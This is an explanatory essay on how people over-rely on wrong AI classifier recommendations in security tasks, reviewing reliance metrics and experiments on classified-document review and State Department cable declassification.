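# Over-reliance on AI classifiers in security work: how wrong AI recommendations lead knowledgeable people to wrong decisions

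## What over-reliance means and how studies measure it

An AI classifier is a computer system that assigns an item to one of a set of classes. Security organisations have many items to sort, such as documents that may hold secrets, emails that may be attacks, aircraft that may be hostile, bags that may hold weapons, and faces that may not match a passport. Often the classifier only recommends a class, and a person decides. People over-rely on the classifier when they follow a wrong recommendation. In a stricter sense, they over-rely only when the classifier leads them to make a mistake they would not have made alone.

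Organisations keep a person in this position largely to catch the classifier's errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe this as a central promise of the arrangement, but add that in practice people often cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Suppose an employee reports an email that asks her to confirm her payroll details. The email is phishing (a fraudulent message meant to steal passwords or money), but the classifier labels it harmless. An analyst reads it with that label on the screen and closes the report instead of raising an alarm. The label may have caused the mistake, or the forgery may have been good enough to fool the analyst anyway. Nobody can tell from this one decision, and that is much of why over-reliance is hard to measure.

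### The vocabulary

A recommendation that matches the true class of the item is correct advice; any other recommendation is wrong advice. A real threat or sensitive item that gets the label "harmless" is a miss, and a harmless item that gets the label "threat" is a false alarm. The base rate is the share of all items that really are threats. With two classes, and a person who can either follow or reject the advice, there are four possible outcomes:

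| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | Right decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| Wrong advice | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Right decision |

With three or more classes, a decision in the bottom right cell can still be wrong, because the person may reject a wrong label and then pick another wrong one.

Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. A hurried analyst may rely on a tool she distrusts. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is commonly defined as either adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to a system when one should not delegate at all. Only the first matters for a classifier that advises. They also note that older automation research called relying too much "misuse" and relying too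 little "disuse". Automation bias, the tendency to use an automated recommendation in place of one's own checking, is one proposed cause of misuse.

Writers on automation also sort errors by what the person did. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a classifier flags a harmless email and the analyst blocks it. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Ibrahim and colleagues note that descriptions of over-reliance often treat it as commission. The two errors are hard to tell apart when a classifier labels every item, because a "harmless" label is also advice, and the analyst follows it by doing nothing. Misses and false alarms are therefore usually clearer to count.

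Plain accuracy can mislead here. If one email in a hundred is malicious, an analyst who calls everything harmless is 99% accurate and useless. Some experiments therefore report d-prime, a statistic from signal detection theory, which is the study of how people tell a signal from noise. It needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the person calls threats, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the person calls threats. Then

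d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1). A d-prime of zero means that the person cannot separate the classes at all. An inspector who catches 80% of dangerous bags, with false alarms on 20% of the safe ones, scores 1.68. A jumpier colleague who catches 95%, with false alarms on 50%, scores 1.64. They are about equally good at telling bags apart and differ in how readily they say "threat".

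### Three rates from one set of decisions

Researchers use "over-reliance" for at least three measures. Agreement is how often people's final decisions match wrong advice. Harmful switching is how often people who had the right answer give it up after seeing wrong advice. Added error, the strictest measure, is how much worse people do on the items where the AI is wrong than they would do unaided. An experiment on skin cancer shows how much these measures can differ. It is not about security, but it has the same structure and unusually complete data.

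Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or benign. Each participant learned five warning signs, then gave a first answer for each photograph, saw the classifier's recommendation, and answered again. The classifier was right on 12 of the 15 photographs, so 150 of the 750 final answers were made after seeing a wrong recommendation.

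After seeing the wrong advice, people agreed with it in 109 of the 150 cases, or 73%. In 63 of those 109, however, they had already chosen the same wrong class before any advice appeared. Only 86 of the 150 first answers were right, and so open to harm. People abandoned 46 of those 86, which gives a switching rate of 53%. And accuracy on these photographs fell from 57% before the advice to 27% after it, an added error of 30 percentage points. So the rate of over-reliance in this experiment is 73%, or 53%, or 30 points, and each figure is correct for what it measures. (Cao and colleagues at one point describe the 73% as switching, which shows how easily the quantities slide into one another.)

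*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance by what people did, and found the same split across the field. Ten used the "traditional" view, which looks only at the advice and the final decision. Ten used the "appropriateness" view, which also looks at the first answer. Two used a third scheme, based on whether the technology's influence helps or harms. The table below compares the two common views for every possible sequence and gives the number of decisions of each kind in the skin cancer experiment, calculated from its totals.

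| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Decisions in Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Right | Appropriate | Not defined | 306 |
| Right | Correct | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not defined | 5 |
| Wrong | Correct | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | 154 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | 135 |
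| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | 46 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not defined | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not defined | 63 |

The views differ on the bottom row, where someone was wrong, saw wrong advice and stayed wrong. Under the traditional view this person over-relied on the advice, but under the appropriateness view there is nothing to classify.

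Schoeffer and colleagues use another measure, which compares the share of all recommendations that people follow with the share that are correct. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and people follow it 90% of the time, some of the recommendations they follow must be wrong, and they over-rely on it in the aggregate. In the skin cancer experiment, people's final answers agreed with the classifier in 569 of 750 cases, or 76%, while the classifier was right 80% of the time. By this measure they slightly under-relied on it, yet the same people gave up more than half of the right answers that the classifier contradicted. A report that a group "over-relied" or "under-relied" on an AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

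The total error count would not have revealed the problem either. With the advice, overall accuracy in the experiment rose from 53% to 67%, and d-prime, calculated from the published counts pooled across all participants, rose from about 0.7 to 1.1. The gain came from a drop in false alarms from 321 to 215, while missed cancers rose from 32 to 34. On one melanoma that the classifier labelled benign with high confidence, the share of participants who were right fell from 86% at first to 46% at the end.

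### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The appropriateness view comes from a 2023 proposal by Max Schemmer and colleagues, and 9 or 10 of the 22 reviewed studies report its two summary scores. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out the four outcomes behind them. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is correct, a person can change to the advice (correct AI reliance) or stay put (incorrect self-reliance). When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, a person can stay put (correct self-reliance) or change (over-reliance). The scores are then

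relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

A perfect user scores 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In the skin cancer experiment, the scores were 0.53 (154 ÷ 289) and 0.47 (40 ÷ 86), respectively.

Those two numbers add up to 1, which is bad because the sum exceeds 1 only if people switch to correct advice more readily than to wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch when switching would help, and one minus relative self-reliance is the rate at which they switch when it would hurt. Someone who switches at random half the time scores 0.5 on both measures, and someone who always defers scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, so both have a sum of 1. Participants in the skin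 cancer experiment switched 53% of the time whether the advice was right or wrong.

Neither score is defined for a decision in which the first answer and the advice agree. If an analyst thinks an email is harmless and the classifier then labels it harmless, she may have deferred to the classifier completely or ignored it when she gives "harmless" as her final answer. Von Felten and colleagues note that one cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. This excludes half of the 750 skin cancer decisions. A score can also be undefined for a whole person, because its denominator is zero if that person never has a right first answer against wrong advice. With more than two classes, the first answer and the advice can both be wrong in different ways, and none of the four outcomes covers that case.

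These scores also require participants to give a first answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies in the review. In many working decisions, the label arrives together with the item. Schoeffer and colleagues base their analysis on this simultaneous arrangement for that reason, and they warn that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Without a first answer, a researcher can still measure agreement with wrong advice. Measuring added error requires an unaided baseline, in which comparable people judge the same items without the advice. Only about five of the 22 studies reported how accuracy with advice compared with accuracy without it.

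### Discriminating and depending

Summaries of this research sometimes state that people's reliance "tracks" the AI's correctness. This can be read in an encouraging way or a worrying way, and both readings can be true of the same people.

The same results can be encouraging, because people discriminate between correct and wrong advice, and worrying, because their accuracy depends on the AI's. People discriminate if the share of correct advice they follow, *f*, is larger than the share of wrong advice they follow, *w*. Their accuracy depends on the AI's if they are right more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. In a two-class task, their accuracy is *f* on the items the AI gets right and 1 − *w* on the items it gets wrong, so this second condition holds if *f* + *w* is more than 1. Both conditions hold for anyone who follows most advice and follows correct advice slightly more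 often than wrong advice.

One clear example is a pilot study of lending decisions, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022). It recruited 121 laypeople online and had each approve or refuse 12 loan applications from a real peer-to-peer lending platform. The AI's recommendation was correct on eight applications and wrong on four. A recommendation counted as correct if it matched the option favoured by a statistical estimate of the return, since nobody can observe what a refused borrower would have repaid. A short practice round included one AI error, so participants knew that the advice could be wrong.

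They followed 81.6% of the correct recommendations and about 65% of the wrong ones, a difference of some 17 points that was very unlikely to be chance. Jakubik and colleagues conclude that people could tell correct from incorrect advice, even without any explanation. That is fair, but the same people were right 81.6% of the time when the AI was right and 35.1% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of more than 46 points. If "follow" is the response and "correct advice" is the signal, their d-prime for telling good advice from bad is about 0.5, which is well above zero but far below what one would want from the final check on the AI's advice.

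The lending pilot had no unaided baseline, which limits what the 46-point gap can prove, because the four applications that the AI got wrong may have been hard for people too. The skin cancer experiment addressed this problem by having participants answer before they saw the advice. On their own, they were right on 52% of the photographs that the classifier got right and 57% of those it got wrong, so the photographs it got wrong were, if anything, slightly easier for them. After the advice, the figures were 77% and 27%. Participants clearly depended on the advice and hardly distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. Their final answers matched correct advice slightly more often than wrong advice (77% against 73%), but they were equally willing to switch in both cases, so this difference does not show that they had judged the advice itself.

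The pilot also illustrates how overall accuracy can hide differences in how people rely on recommendations, a point that Schoeffer and colleagues later made in general form in a paper that shares several authors with the pilot. One group in the pilot saw the expected profit or loss for each option next to the recommendation. This is a kind of explanation, which means anything shown with a recommendation to justify it. That group followed 71% of the wrong recommendations, against 62% in the group that saw no explanation, though with so few participants the difference may be chance (p = 0.14). It also followed more of the correct recommendations, so overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 65.5% with the profit figures and 65.9% without.

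### When the advice pays

In an invented example, a classifier is right about 180 of the 200 items on a test and wrong about the other 20. People working unaided are right on 80% of the 180 and 70% of the 20. Another group, equally skilled, sees the classifier's recommendations and is right on 95% of the 180 and 40% of the 20.

| | AI right (180 items) | AI wrong (20 items) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
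| Unaided people | 144 | 14 | 158 |
| Aided people | 171 | 8 | 179 |
| AI alone | 180 | 0 | 180 |

The advice raises total accuracy from 79% to 89.5% but lowers accuracy on the AI-wrong items by 30 percentage points. A report on this tool could open with either fact. The bottom row shows that the aided people get one fewer item right than the classifier would have alone. They correct eight of its errors, shown in the middle column, but overrule it nine times when it is right.

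Whether the advice is worth having depends on how often the classifier is right. Let *p* be that share. On an item where the AI is right, the advice raises the chance of a right decision by 15 points (from 80% to 95%). On an item where the AI is wrong, it lowers the chance by 30 points. The advice helps on balance if

0.15 × *p* > 0.30 × (1 − *p*)

which works out as *p* > 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or two thirds. A classifier that is right less often than that makes these people worse overall.

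This treats all errors alike, and in security they seldom are. An AI-wrong item may be a weapon that the classifier labelled as a hairdryer, while the added successes may mostly be hairdryers that no longer need a hand search. Suppose each added error on an AI-wrong item costs *k* times what each added success gains. The condition becomes

0.15 × *p* > 0.30 × *k* × (1 − *p*)

and with *k* = 10 the break-even accuracy is 3 ÷ 3.15, a little over 95%. The classifier in the example, at 90%, falls short. Its advice brings 27 added successes and six added errors, and at ten to one that is a net loss. (At 90% the balance tips once an added error costs more than four and a half times an added success, since 27 ÷ 6 = 4.5.) So the same table describes a large improvement or a dangerous tool, and which of the two it is depends on a cost ratio that no experiment on human judgement can supply.

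This calculation assumes that people behave the same way whatever the classifier's accuracy, which is probably wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly capable systems and under-relied on weaker ones. If this holds generally, a better classifier would be wrong less often, but people would catch fewer of its remaining errors, so the true break-even point would be higher than the one calculated here.

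### Is it a mistake to follow a good adviser?

One objection to the term "over-reliance" is that it seems to blame analysts for lacking information that nobody gave them. If a classifier is right nine times out of ten and an analyst is right eight times out of ten, it is sensible for her to follow the classifier, even though she will sometimes be wrong as a result. Similarly, we wouldn't say someone over-relied on a weather forecast because it rained on one day that was forecast to be dry.

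Schoeffer and colleagues give the complaint a precise form. Imagine somebody who cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice at all, and who follows some share *A* of it at random. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, that person's expected accuracy is

*A* × *a* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *a*)

With a classifier that is right 70% of the time, someone who follows 70% of its recommendations can expect to be right 58% of the time. As long as *a* is above one half, expected accuracy rises with *A*. So people who cannot tell good advice from bad cannot expect to beat the AI, and each time they override it on a hunch, they lower their expected accuracy. Their best policy is to follow every recommendation, but studies will count each wrong one they follow as over-reliance.

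Their analysis also shows that to be more accurate than an AI of accuracy *a*, a person must follow a share of its recommendations greater than 2*a* − 1. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, that means more than 90%. An analyst who overrides it on one item in eight will be less accurate than the classifier, however good her judgement, because it makes too few errors for most of her overrides to be correct.

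Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld call reliance "outcome-graded" when it is judged by whether the advice turned out to be correct, and "strategy-graded" when it is judged by whether following the advice was the better choice, given how well the person and the AI could each be expected to perform. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a way to calculate strategy-graded reliance. They start from a contradiction in the literature that also appears in the worked example. People aided by AI often do better than unaided people but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more. Yet many researchers who examine the errors find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have relied on it less.

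They solve this by looking only at disagreements. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person's final decision matches the AI's when the person's own answer differs from it. They then compare real people, at four points, with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees both answers and picks one each time. In the 200-item example, the unaided people would disagree with the classifier on 50 items. The classifier is right on 36 of these and the people are right on the other 14. If nobody drops an answer the classifier agrees with, the aided people side with it in 33 of the 50 disagreements, correctly in 27 and wrongly in six.

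| Quantity in the framework of Guo and colleagues | What the decision-maker does | Right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always sides with whichever adviser is better on average | 180 |
| Rational benchmark | Sides with the right adviser at every disagreement | 194 |
| Mis-reliant rational benchmark | Sides with the AI only 33 times, but on the best 33 | 191 |
| Observed behaviour | Sides with the AI 33 times, six of them badly chosen | 179 |

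Combining person and machine could add at most 14 items, the distance from baseline to benchmark. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall of real people by this distance and split the result into two parts. Reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom, is (194 − 191) ÷ 14, or about 0.2. Discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it on the wrong occasions, is (191 − 179) ÷ 14, or nearly 0.9. These people have the amount of reliance roughly right. They side with the AI in 66% of disagreements, and the ideal is 72%, so on this definition they under-rely. A warning to trust the AI less would do little for them, because their main difficulty is telling which recommendations to refuse.

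This version of the benchmark unrealistically assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the right answer at each disagreement. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the resulting figure as an upper bound. They obtain a lower one by grouping similar cases, so that the ideal decision-maker can use only what the cases in a group have in common.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments and changed the accepted interpretation of one of them. In that experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had given online workers multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as the workers. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on the AI more than the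 ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from which questions people accepted the advice on, rather than how often they accepted it. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting them, so the design was a poor test of whether people and machines complement each other.

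The third re-analysis covers an experiment in which Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others answered before seeing it and then revised, as in the two-step experiments described earlier. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Asking for a first answer therefore seems to change how people use the advice, so rates from two-step experiments may not carry over to security work where people see the label from the start.

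Under the decision-theoretic reply, much of the complaint is valid, because an analyst who follows a strong classifier and cannot spot its errors has done nothing foolish. But the reply requires a value for every kind of error. Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the ideal policy may be to accept "threat" labels freely and double-check "harmless" ones, which a single level of reliance cannot express. The reply also leaves out that sensible deference can still let an attacker through. The strategy-graded measure is the fair one for judging the analyst, but an organisation deciding whether to install the classifier needs to know the added error on items the AI gets wrong, weighted by the harm those errors cause.

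Most of what researchers know about these quantities comes from studies of novices. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The lending pilot and the skin cancer experiment also used novices. Domain knowledge, meaning training or experience in the task itself, could change the results in either direction. For example, a trained inspector working unaided might be right on 90% of the items the classifier gets wrong, while a layperson might be right on half. The inspector could then correct far more of the classifier's errors than the layperson could, but she would also lose far more accuracy on those items if she accepted its answers without checking.

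## Reviewing documents for classified information

A derivative classifier is a technical expert, perhaps in the electronics of one weapon system, who reads documents in her field and decides how secret they are. She compares each document with a classification guide, a set of rules recording what other officials have already decided needs protection. She then assigns the document a level (such as Confidential or Secret) and a category (the kind of secret it is under the law). Software can now suggest the same answer, so to avoid confusion this section calls the person a reviewer.

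A reviewer has to know the jargon well enough to notice when a passage touches on a protected topic, and know the classification guide well enough to find the rule that applies. Reviewers also have more to read every year.

If a reviewer passes a classified document as unclassified, somebody may publish it, and that can't be undone. If she marks a harmless document as classified, people who need it may not get it, but a later reviewer can still correct the mistake. The scoring in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) reflects this difference. One of its measures, F2, gives recall (the share of sensitive documents that the reviewer finds) twice the weight of precision (the share of flagged documents that are sensitive).

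False alarms still cause harm. In a memo of 5 October 2026, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, complained that incorrect classifications burden security systems and slow innovation by trapping data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In a notice two months earlier, the Air Force blamed outdated programs for high error rates and frequent overclassification.

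### Short excerpts with planted errors

Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, tested what reviewers do when software suggests an answer. The three work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. For their first experiment they took 24 excerpts of about ten lines each from documents on one weapon system, and asked 14 reviewers to call each excerpt classified or unclassified. Half of the excerpts came with correct advice, a quarter with wrong advice and a quarter with none, so each reviewer saw this mixture:

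| | Correct advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 classified excerpts | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 unclassified excerpts | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The test had four versions, and the same excerpt appeared under different conditions in different versions, so a hard excerpt did not always count against the same condition. Some excerpts came without advice, which gave the researchers a baseline for measuring how much error the advice added.

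The advice came in two styles. One followed a machine-learning model, which had picked out terms that distinguish classified from unclassified documents on the subject and combined them into a score. The other followed an ontological model, a map of concepts and their relations that Sandia had built from the classification guide to match texts to the guide's rules. In both styles, the reviewer saw a verdict in colored letters, red for classified and green for unclassified. The researchers made up the wrong verdicts themselves.

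They calculated each reviewer's d-prime separately for excerpts with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. D-prime was highest with correct advice and lowest with wrong advice, and the differences between all three conditions were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

AI labels can change a reviewer's d-prime without changing how well she reads. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of classified excerpts and wrongly flags 20% of the others, for a d-prime of 1.68. If each label shifts her answers ten percentage points toward what it recommends, she catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% when the labels are correct (d-prime 2.56), and catches 70% and wrongly flags 30% when they are wrong (1.05). Her skill is the same in all three cases, so the differences in d-prime measure how much the labels influence her answers.

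Stites and colleagues then looked at the classified excerpts alone, where a mistake meant failing to identify classified material. For security reasons, they withheld the accuracy figures and gave only percentage changes from the baseline. When the machine-learning model labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and displayed its list of key terms, accuracy fell by 25%. If reviewers caught 80% of such excerpts unaided, for example, a 25% fall would mean they caught only 60%.

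No other condition, including those with correct advice, differed significantly from the baseline on these excerpts. Stites and colleagues nevertheless write that correct advice significantly improved the identification of classified information. They base this on the rise in d-prime, which covers both classes of excerpt, so some or all of the rise may have come from fewer false alarms.

Reviewers who correctly judged an excerpt unclassified took longer when the software had flagged it as classified, probably because they reread it to look for the secret. On classified excerpts, the advice made no measurable difference to how long correct answers took, so there is no sign that a wrong "unclassified" label prompts the same rereading.

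### How much the 25% can support

The 25% fall is based on few decisions. There were only fourteen reviewers, and each saw only four classified excerpts with wrong advice, divided between the two models. If the division was even, each reviewer judged two excerpts in the critical condition, which makes 28 decisions in all. A 25% fall would then mean at most seven extra misses across the whole experiment, whatever the baseline.

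The statistical test gives t(13) = 2.75, a p-value a little under 0.02. That would be reasonable evidence from a single planned comparison, but there were six advice conditions to compare with the baseline, and Stites and colleagues mention no correction for this. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual 0.05 threshold by six, and the result does not meet that stricter threshold. The d-prime finding is more reliable because it draws on all 24 excerpts. However, each person saw only two wrongly flagged unclassified excerpts, so a reviewer's false-alarm rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and d-prime has no finite value at 0% or 100% unless the researcher makes an adjustment.

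Stites and colleagues also say that reviewers were more likely to comply with a wrong verdict when the model gave them more information, and they see a parallel in Sandia's earlier study of spam detection. But the design doesn't isolate the effect of information. When the machine-learning model wrongly cleared a classified excerpt, the screen still showed its term list, the highlighted terms in the text and a score below 0.5. When the ontological model did so, the screen showed only the verdict. The two cases therefore differed in the kind of model, the look of the display and the presence of a score, as well as in the presence of an explanation, and any of these could be responsible. Stites and colleagues also don't report a significant difference between the two kinds of wrong advice. Accuracy fell significantly below the baseline with one and not with the other, which is weaker evidence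 than a direct contrast, especially with so few decisions. Testing the effect of the explanation would require giving reviewers the same wrong verdict from the same model with and without its term list.

These reviewers wrongly called classified excerpts unclassified more often than they did with no advice. The researchers suggest that explanations might do harm because reviewers took the extra information as further evidence that classified material was present, but that belief would have led them to call the excerpts classified, which was correct.

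A more likely guess is that the highlights made the green verdict look well founded. The wrong verdicts came with the same highlighted terms as the correct ones, so a reviewer who saw suspicious words highlighted next to a low score may have concluded that the words were harmless in this context. Or the highlights may have kept her attention on those terms when the sentence that mattered was elsewhere. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and both are compatible with no explanation effect.

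The study may understate the danger in real work for two reasons. A third of the advice was wrong, so an attentive reviewer could notice and discount it. The researchers also chose the errors, whereas a real model would tend to fail on particular kinds of text, possibly the kinds that people also find hard. But the study may also overstate the danger, because the reviewers knew that nobody would release a document based on their answers, so they may have been less careful.

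### Full documents and an interactive guide

The second experiment was closer to the real job. Seven participants read whole documents, from one to 113 pages long, about the same weapon system. Each participant had up to 16 documents to read, 12 of them classified, and finished between five and 14. Half of the documents came with advice, which this time was the actual output of the ontological model.

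The guide appeared beside the document, with a tick next to every rule the model had matched. Participants could click an annotation to jump to the corresponding passage, and could tick or untick rules and see the suggested classification change. Their answer counted as correct only if both the level and the category were right.

On classified documents, correct advice raised accuracy by 100% over the baseline (95% confidence interval 43% to 157%) and cut the time for a correct answer by 42%. The underlying accuracy figures are withheld, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if the percentage compares group averages, participants without advice were right on at most half of the classified documents. That result is less damning than it sounds because they had to get both parts of the answer right. Participants without advice still had the interactive guide, which could suggest a classification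 when they ticked a rule.

With wrong advice, accuracy was 14% above the baseline, with an interval from −85% to +113%. That interval includes both losing most of a reviewer's accuracy and more than doubling it, and Stites and colleagues sensibly decline to interpret the result. The interval should be even wider, because they calculated it with a multiplier meant for large samples. The standard multiplier for seven people would widen it by about a quarter.

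The result therefore does not show that full documents or an interactive guide protect reviewers from wrong advice. Stites and colleagues suggest that access to the guide may have helped participants overcome the model's errors. This is possible, but each person had only two classified documents with wrong advice, which gives at most 14 such decisions, and not everyone finished. The wrong advice also came from the model's real errors, so it appeared on different documents from the correct advice. If people found those documents easier than the rest, the average could conceal a harmful effect. The ontological model's errors had also produced no significant fall in performance in the first experiment, where nobody had an interactive guide.

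### Confidence in accepted errors

In the second experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On classified documents, they were generally more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But when the model had labelled a classified document "unclassified", participants who wrongly accepted the label were more confident than those who correctly rejected it.

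The difference in confidence may be noise, since Stites and colleagues ran no statistical tests in this experiment and the comparison splits at most 14 decisions into two groups. But a real difference would not be surprising. A reviewer who agrees with the software has a second opinion supporting her own, while one who disagrees has to trust her judgment over a system that is usually right. It is reasonable to feel surer when agreeing, even though in this case agreeing lets the secret out. It is also possible that the advice had no effect. Participants gave no answer before seeing the software's verdict, so some of those who accepted it may already have been confident in the same wrong answer.

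If the pattern holds, it would undermine the safeguard of having reviewers rate their confidence and send doubtful documents to a colleague. The colleague would receive many documents on which the reviewer had rightly overruled the software, while the software's misses that the reviewer had accepted would go through without a second review.

Stites and colleagues argue from this that a model's remaining errors may become harder to notice as the model improves, because people tend to overlook targets that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They write of rare model errors in the second experiment, yet the advice was wrong on a third of the classified documents that came with advice, the same share as in the first. A test would have to give reviewers a long run of good advice before showing them a wrong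 label.

The paper describes other limits. At work, an unsure reviewer can go back to the guide or ask a colleague. Over time she would learn where the software fails, but she might also stop checking its recommendations.

### Reviewers without years of practice

Government records that are not military secrets also need checking before public release, because they may contain personal details or remarks that could damage relations with another country. Three years before the Sandia paper, McDonald and colleagues at the University of Glasgow studied this task with eight people who had a background in politics or international relations and knew freedom of information law, but were not expert reviewers. The participants trained for an hour, practiced on eight documents, and then reviewed 60 real government documents in three batches of 20, each containing five sensitive documents.

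One batch came without advice. Another came with labels from a simulated classifier that caught three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the other 15. In the last batch, every label was correct. Participants were supposed to highlight the sensitive text before calling a document sensitive, which made it harder to agree blindly with a "sensitive" label than with a "not sensitive" label, which required no highlighting.

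| | No advice | Error-prone classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents found | 32.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| Other documents correctly passed | 68.3% | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| Reading speed, words per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

The gain is large, even with a classifier that misses 40% of the sensitive documents. Part of it may come from differences between the documents, since each condition had its own fixed batch. The unaided group was also a very weak baseline. Its members found a third of the sensitive documents and wrongly flagged nearly a third of the others, as one would expect from guessing. People who judge this poorly on their own have good reason to follow the labels, and participants with the error-prone classifier did about as well as the classifier alone, which would have found 60% of the sensitive documents and passed 80% of the others. When the labels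 were perfect, participants still overruled some of them and were less accurate as a result.

McDonald and colleagues do not report results separately for correctly and wrongly labelled documents, so their table can't show whether wrong labels made participants less accurate, but it does allow a rough estimate. With the error-prone classifier, the eight participants found 23 of 40 sensitive documents, counting each document once per person. The classifier had labelled 24 of those 40 correctly and 16 wrongly. If participants accepted correct "sensitive" labels 85% of the time, as they did in the batch with perfect labels, about 20 of the 23 documents they found were correctly labelled. That would leave two or three found among the 16 wrongly labelled ones, or roughly 16%, half the rate participants achieved without a classifier.

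The estimate depends heavily on how often participants accepted correct labels. If they accepted only 75% of them, the same arithmetic gives 31% accuracy on the wrongly labelled documents, which would mean the wrong labels did almost no harm. Total accuracy on sensitive documents rose by 25 points, but the data are consistent with either substantial over-reliance or hardly any.

Participants who called a document harmless after the classifier had flagged it read 16% more slowly than they did on harmless-looking documents without advice. When they called a document sensitive despite a "not sensitive" label, they slowed by 3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the larger slowdown came with the flag, as in the Sandia excerpts, where only the false flag added reading time.

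Both studies assume that each document has a true label, which is a shaky assumption for sensitivity review. McDonald and colleagues treated one expert's judgement of each document as the truth. In earlier work, they had found only moderate agreement among four experts who reviewed the same 50 documents, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the answers marked wrong in the table may therefore be defensible opinions. A detailed classification guide should leave less room for disagreement, but Stites and colleagues do not report how often experts using the same guide disagree.

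### Declassification and redaction in practice

Governments have started using these classifiers without waiting for larger experiments. The US State Department uses machine learning on diplomatic cables, which it has to review for automatic declassification after 25 years. According to the American Historical Association, the department trained a model on reviewers' past decisions to sort cables into those that can be released, those that need protection, and those it is unsure about. By June 2024, the model had processed 450,000 cables and cut the volume that people had to review by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People review the cables that the model is unsure about and check the quality of its decisions on the rest.

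Unlike at Sandia, most cables have no reviewer who could be misled, because the department has delegated the decision to the model. Over-reliance can still occur in the quality check, where reviewers receive a small share of the model's confident decisions "for confirmation", in FedScoop's words. The department can retrain the model if reviewers contradict enough of these decisions. If reviewers can see the model's decision while they check it, the evidence from Sandia applies to them.

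If a sample of 1,000 confident decisions contained 30 errors, reviewers who didn't know what the model decided might find 24 of them. If seeing its decision lowered their accuracy by the 25% that Stites and colleagues reported, they would find 18. The department would then estimate the error rate at 1.8% instead of the true 3%, and might not retrain a model that needs it. Hiding the model's decision from the reviewers would remove this risk with almost no extra effort.

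The reported performance figures don't establish how many secrets the model misses. A State Department official, Eric Stein, said that the model was 97% as accurate as humans and that some of the remaining 3% came from faulty data, Federal News Network reported. That figure measures agreement with past human decisions, including mistaken ones. It is also of little use for estimating misses without the base rate. If 3% of cables needed protection, a model that released every cable would score 97%. In 2026 another official, Timothy Kootz, said that the department's tools review cables faster and more consistently than a human team, in a panel discussion that Federal News Network (2026) published with a software vendor's sponsorship. Consistency is useful, but a consistent model can still miss the same kind of secret every time.

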